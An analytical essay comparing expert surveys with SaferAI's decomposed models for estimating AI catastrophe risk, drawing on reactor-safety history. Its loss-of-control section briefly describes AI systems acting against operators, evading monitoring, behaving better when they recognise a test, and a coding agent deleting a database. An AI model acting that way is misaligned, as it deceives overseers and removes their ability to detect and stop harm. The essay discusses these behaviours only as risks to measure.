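SaferAI's cyber models are expensive to fill in. The only scenario that human experts estimated cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. Asking experts directly how likely a catastrophe is and publishing their answers would be far quicker. Two surveys published in 2026 did roughly that and got very different estimates.

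### The survey of 24 risks

The survey by MIT and the University of Queensland, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), had 272 respondents from 37 countries. Respondents needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. About 45 per cent worked at universities, 5 per cent in government and 4 per cent at frontier AI companies. Nearly four in five were from Europe or North America. Some respondents volunteered. The team also invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 20 per cent of them completed the survey.

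The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 34 rated environmental harm and 163 rated the lack of transparency in AI systems.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the five years to September 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy, privacy or infrastructure. The experts did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new protections specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and companies make cost-effective efforts.

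| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe under business as usual. With "pragmatic" mitigation, five risks, including environmental harm and inequality, stayed above 10 per cent, and none fell below 5 per cent. The team deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

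These figures don't give a total, because the categories overlap. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, that could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Eighteen independent risks of 10 per cent each would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but overlapping categories aren't independent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for an overall probability and warn readers not to infer one.

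They also give a 95 per cent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities. This interval shows only how much the average might move with a different sample of similar experts. The risk itself could lie far outside it if the experts share a mistake.

The University of Queensland's press release *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) quoted one researcher as putting the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or higher unless something changes. He described the catastrophe as over a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or a worldwide collapse of democracy and civil rights. The experts gave no separate probability for the million deaths, though many readers will remember only that outcome. Another researcher said that risks at that level would be intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. They would be, but a nuclear regulator would first ask which accident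 the number described and how the analysts had calculated it.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments about world politics. The institute also put the questions to members of the public.

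It defined catastrophe much more strictly, as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Experts answered for two possible futures, one with slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and one with rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
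|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62 per cent chance, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent.

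To get a single probability of catastrophe from the two futures, a reader also needs the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) pointed out that, for the panel's first report that year, the institute had asked what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress by 2030. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But that answer could come from a forecaster who was certain that 23 in every 100 members would choose "rapid" or from one who saw a 23 per cent chance that all of them would.

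The institute later corrected the wording, but the difference matters. If rapid progress really had a 23 per cent chance, and the slow figures applied the rest of the time, the probability of catastrophe by 2100 would be

0.23 × 10 + 0.77 × 2 = 3.8 per cent.

If rapid progress had no chance at all, it would be 2 per cent.

### Why the answers differ so much

Most of the gap between the surveys comes from how they define harm. The institute's threshold, a tenth of humanity, is more than 800 million deaths, over 800 times the university survey's threshold of one million. The university survey also grouped harms of very different sizes together as catastrophes. If a government values preventing a death at $10 million, a million deaths equal $10 trillion, a hundred times the survey's financial threshold of $100 billion. The survey's examples of catastrophe also included a power failure across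 several countries.

But the definition cannot explain the whole difference between the surveys. The institute's experts thought that if the smaller event happened, there was a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031. Combined with their 62 per cent estimate, this implies about a 16 per cent chance by then. The smaller event should be more likely than an event that meets the university survey's definition, because almost any such event, apart from intangible harms, would also count as the smaller one. Yet the university's experts gave 21.5 per cent to a single risk over a slightly shorter period.

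One reason may be that Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the institute reports medians. Asking people to spread 100 points over five levels may also encourage them to put a few points on the worst one, which would help explain why all 24 risks were given at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

The estimate a government gets also depends largely on whom it asks. Hadshar describes a tournament that the institute ran in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The superforecasters put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.01 per cent, and the AI specialists put it at 0.35 per cent. For the same outcome by 2100, the figures were 2.13 and 12 per cent. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who already disagreed about the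 risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

It is hard to say whether experts or superforecasters deserve more trust. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be unusually worried, and that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. But superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting political events that happen fairly often. In the 2026 survey, they gave the smaller AI disaster a higher probability than the experts did, so they are not simply less worried about AI.

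Even for a single group of experts, a published median doesn't show how much they disagree or how uncertain each of them is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

### What a detailed model can leave out

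Critics of SaferAI's approach accept that surveys are imperfect but think asking experts directly for the total would give a better estimate. An expert who has seen everything a new AI model can do knows far more about it than two benchmark scores show. The expert can also allow for effects that a fixed chain of multiplications ignores. More criminals will try an attack if it becomes very profitable, but as losses grow, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. AI may also help defenders find flaws in their own software, though they must then fix those flaws before attackers use them.

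The critics' best argument is that experts' agreement on every input can hide a large disagreement about the result. This casts doubt on an advantage that SaferAI's team sees in narrow questions, which is that experts agree on them more easily.

Suppose criminals make 200 attacks a year, 5 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $10 million. Two experts agree that a new AI model would double the success rate, so the risk model's estimate rises to $20 million. But one of them also expects the higher success rate to attract five times as many attacks, which would raise the total to $100 million. The other expects defenders to push the success rate back to 5 per cent, keeping the total at $10 million. The estimate would still be $20 million, with a narrow uncertainty band, because nobody asked the experts how attackers and defenders would respond.

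SaferAI's team largely concedes this weakness. It could add the missing connections, but experts would then have to estimate those too, and bad estimates might do more harm than leaving the connections out. But the example suggests a remedy. Once the analysts know that the experts disagree about how attackers and defenders will respond, they can ask about that separately and show the result under each answer. They need to ask directly about the total to discover the disagreement, but they don't have to use the total experts give as their final estimate.

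### What a direct question can hide

SaferAI's main reply is that experts who estimate a total may be thinking about different events. Its team found that experts interpreted even narrow questions differently. Interpretations of a broad question can differ widely, as in the comments that Saeri and colleagues collected on AI systems pursuing their own goals. One expert gave examples ranging from a coding agent that deletes a company's database to a laboratory system whose virus kills humanity. Another was thinking of a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A third expected many small systems, each pursuing a narrow goal such as profit, to cause a lot of limited damage. A fourth doubted that current tools could form goals of their own. Because these experts had different events in mind, the average of their probabilities is not the probability of any one of these events.

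This variety may be useful if each expert considers the whole range of scenarios and gives one probability for all of it. Nobody knows which scenario will happen, so a panel that imagines several may cover the possibilities better than analysts who pick one. But if each expert considers only one scenario, the average can be far too low. For example, if four experts each give 4 per cent to a different scenario, and no two of the scenarios can happen together, the total probability is 16 per cent, but the average estimate is 4 per cent.

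SaferAI's team also argues that narrow questions are easier to answer. It relies partly on three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which more detailed questions produced better estimates, but it admits that those studies may not apply to this kind of risk model. Its own experts made some serious mistakes on narrow questions, including an answer below the baseline. Better answers to the parts could still produce a worse total if analysts combine them badly.

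A stronger argument for breaking an estimate into parts is that the parts show what causes the risk. In the ransomware scenario, attackers without AI had more trouble gaining extra privileges on a computer than moving from it to other machines. With the AI of late 2025, moving to other machines was harder. A hospital can use that to decide what to protect, but a forecast of total damage would not help with that decision. Analysts could ask experts what drives their totals, but a model with explicit steps lets other people see exactly where they disagree.

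### What happened when reactor experts tried both

The reactor record does not settle whether direct estimates are better than breaking the risk into parts. In 1957 the AEC polled experts about a major accident and reported a probability of around one in a million per reactor-year. The Reactor Safety Study later estimated the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, and of an accident with ten or more early deaths at one in 3 million. The polled figure was fairly close to the estimate for early deaths but 50 times lower than the one for a core melt. Breaking the accident into parts showed that the chance of a core melt and the chance of a deadly accident were different questions.

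But when the AEC had earlier tried to work from diagrams and component data, in the mid-1960s, it got probabilities as low as one in 10 quadrillion, mainly because it mishandled common-cause failures. Any engineer asked directly would have been right to reject that figure, so a direct estimate is a useful check against such errors, even if nobody would want to license a reactor based on it.

Lewis and colleagues' defense of the subjective probabilities in the 1975 study was about engineers judging single steps of a kind the engineers knew from experience, not a core melt as a whole. They thought very large errors were most likely where there was no experience at all.

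By that standard, the two AI surveys asked for the hardest kind of estimate, because nobody has seen AI kill a million people, let alone a tenth of humanity. SaferAI's questions are closer to what the Group defended, since security specialists have seen many real break-ins, though none by attackers using the more capable AI that SaferAI asked them to imagine. Reactor analysts could also use measured failure rates for much of the calculation, so their trees turned data into an estimate of something they could not observe, whereas the calculation adds less when most of the inputs are opinions.

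### Loss of control

The hardest case is loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. SaferAI has begun applying its quantitative method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it is taking a very different, more qualitative approach to loss of control, and this seems right.

A simple chain might have four steps: an AI system acts against its operators' wishes, monitoring misses it, people fail to stop it once they notice, and the result is mass harm. Researchers can study the early steps in tests and in incidents such as those of July 2026. Suppose this evidence puts the first two together at one in 100 a year. Nobody has any experience of the last two, and experts' estimates for each range from one in 1,000 to one in two. The total is then somewhere between

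0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001 = one in 100 million

and

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = one in 400.

A single number from the middle of that range would be as arbitrary as the study's figure for three control rods. Even the upper limit is unreliable. Unlike a pump, an AI system that can recognise a test may behave better during the test than in use. An AI system capable enough to evade monitoring is also likely to be harder to stop, so the steps are not independent.

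Some ways of losing control have no obvious first step. One respondent to the university survey feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents and then find that it could not just turn them off. A tree that starts with a single failure would probably miss this. If people lost control of their institutions but survived, a survey that counts only deaths would probably miss it too.

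A qualitative study can still be rigorous. It can describe each path to catastrophe, list the barriers along it, identify which barriers researchers have tested, and list the signs that a barrier is failing. Lewis and colleagues recommended a similar approach for reactors where data were scarce.

If a decision requires a number, asking whether the risk is above some level is easier than asking for its exact size. Suppose a government will tolerate a one in 500 chance of an AI disaster per year, and risks other than loss of control already account for one in 1,000. Loss of control would then change the decision only if its risk was above one in 1,000 per year. The university survey's 9 per cent over five years, with mitigation, is nearly 2 per cent a year, about 19 times that threshold. The institute's 0.08 per cent by 2030, under slow progress, is well below the threshold, even though it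 covers every way AI could cause a catastrophe. The two surveys would therefore lead to opposite decisions, mainly because they define the disaster differently. The government would have to choose a definition before asking anyone for a probability.

### Publishing both estimates

SaferAI's team would also like to collect direct estimates to calibrate its detailed models, but it has lacked the time and money. A government study could afford both direct estimates and detailed models. Their results could be meaningfully compared only if they covered the same harm, period, country and assumptions about safeguards.

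The experts should give their direct estimates before they see the risk model's result, because people tend to stay close to a number they have just read. Interviewers should then ask them to explain any large difference between the two figures. Suppose the risk model gives 0.5 per cent and the median expert 5 per cent. If most experts attribute the gap to a kind of attack that the model omits, the analysts know what to add. An expert who was thinking of a much smaller disaster can answer again. Some of the gap will probably remain, and the institute should publish it with the reasons.

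Averaging the two estimates would be a mistake. The arithmetic mean of 0.5 and 5 per cent is 2.75 per cent, and the geometric mean is about 1.6 per cent, but neither has any evidence behind it beyond the two estimates. Analysts should also avoid adjusting the model's inputs until its result agrees with the experts, because the agreement would look like independent confirmation when the model had been fitted to the experts' estimate.

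About a page would be enough to publish the direct estimates properly. It would give the exact question, the number of respondents, their backgrounds, and the full spread of answers, with specialists and superforecasters shown separately. Readers could then see whether a figure of 5 per cent meant that everyone was mildly worried or that a few people were very worried.

Both methods can also forecast events common enough to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress was slow, or $31 billion if it was rapid. For 2031, the forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion. SaferAI's method could forecast the same totals if its scenarios covered the frauds that make up much of them. After a few years, an institute would know which method had done better on ordinary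 crime. It would learn much less about how well either method forecasts catastrophes, but a method that repeatedly failed on ordinary crime would be hard to defend for rarer events.
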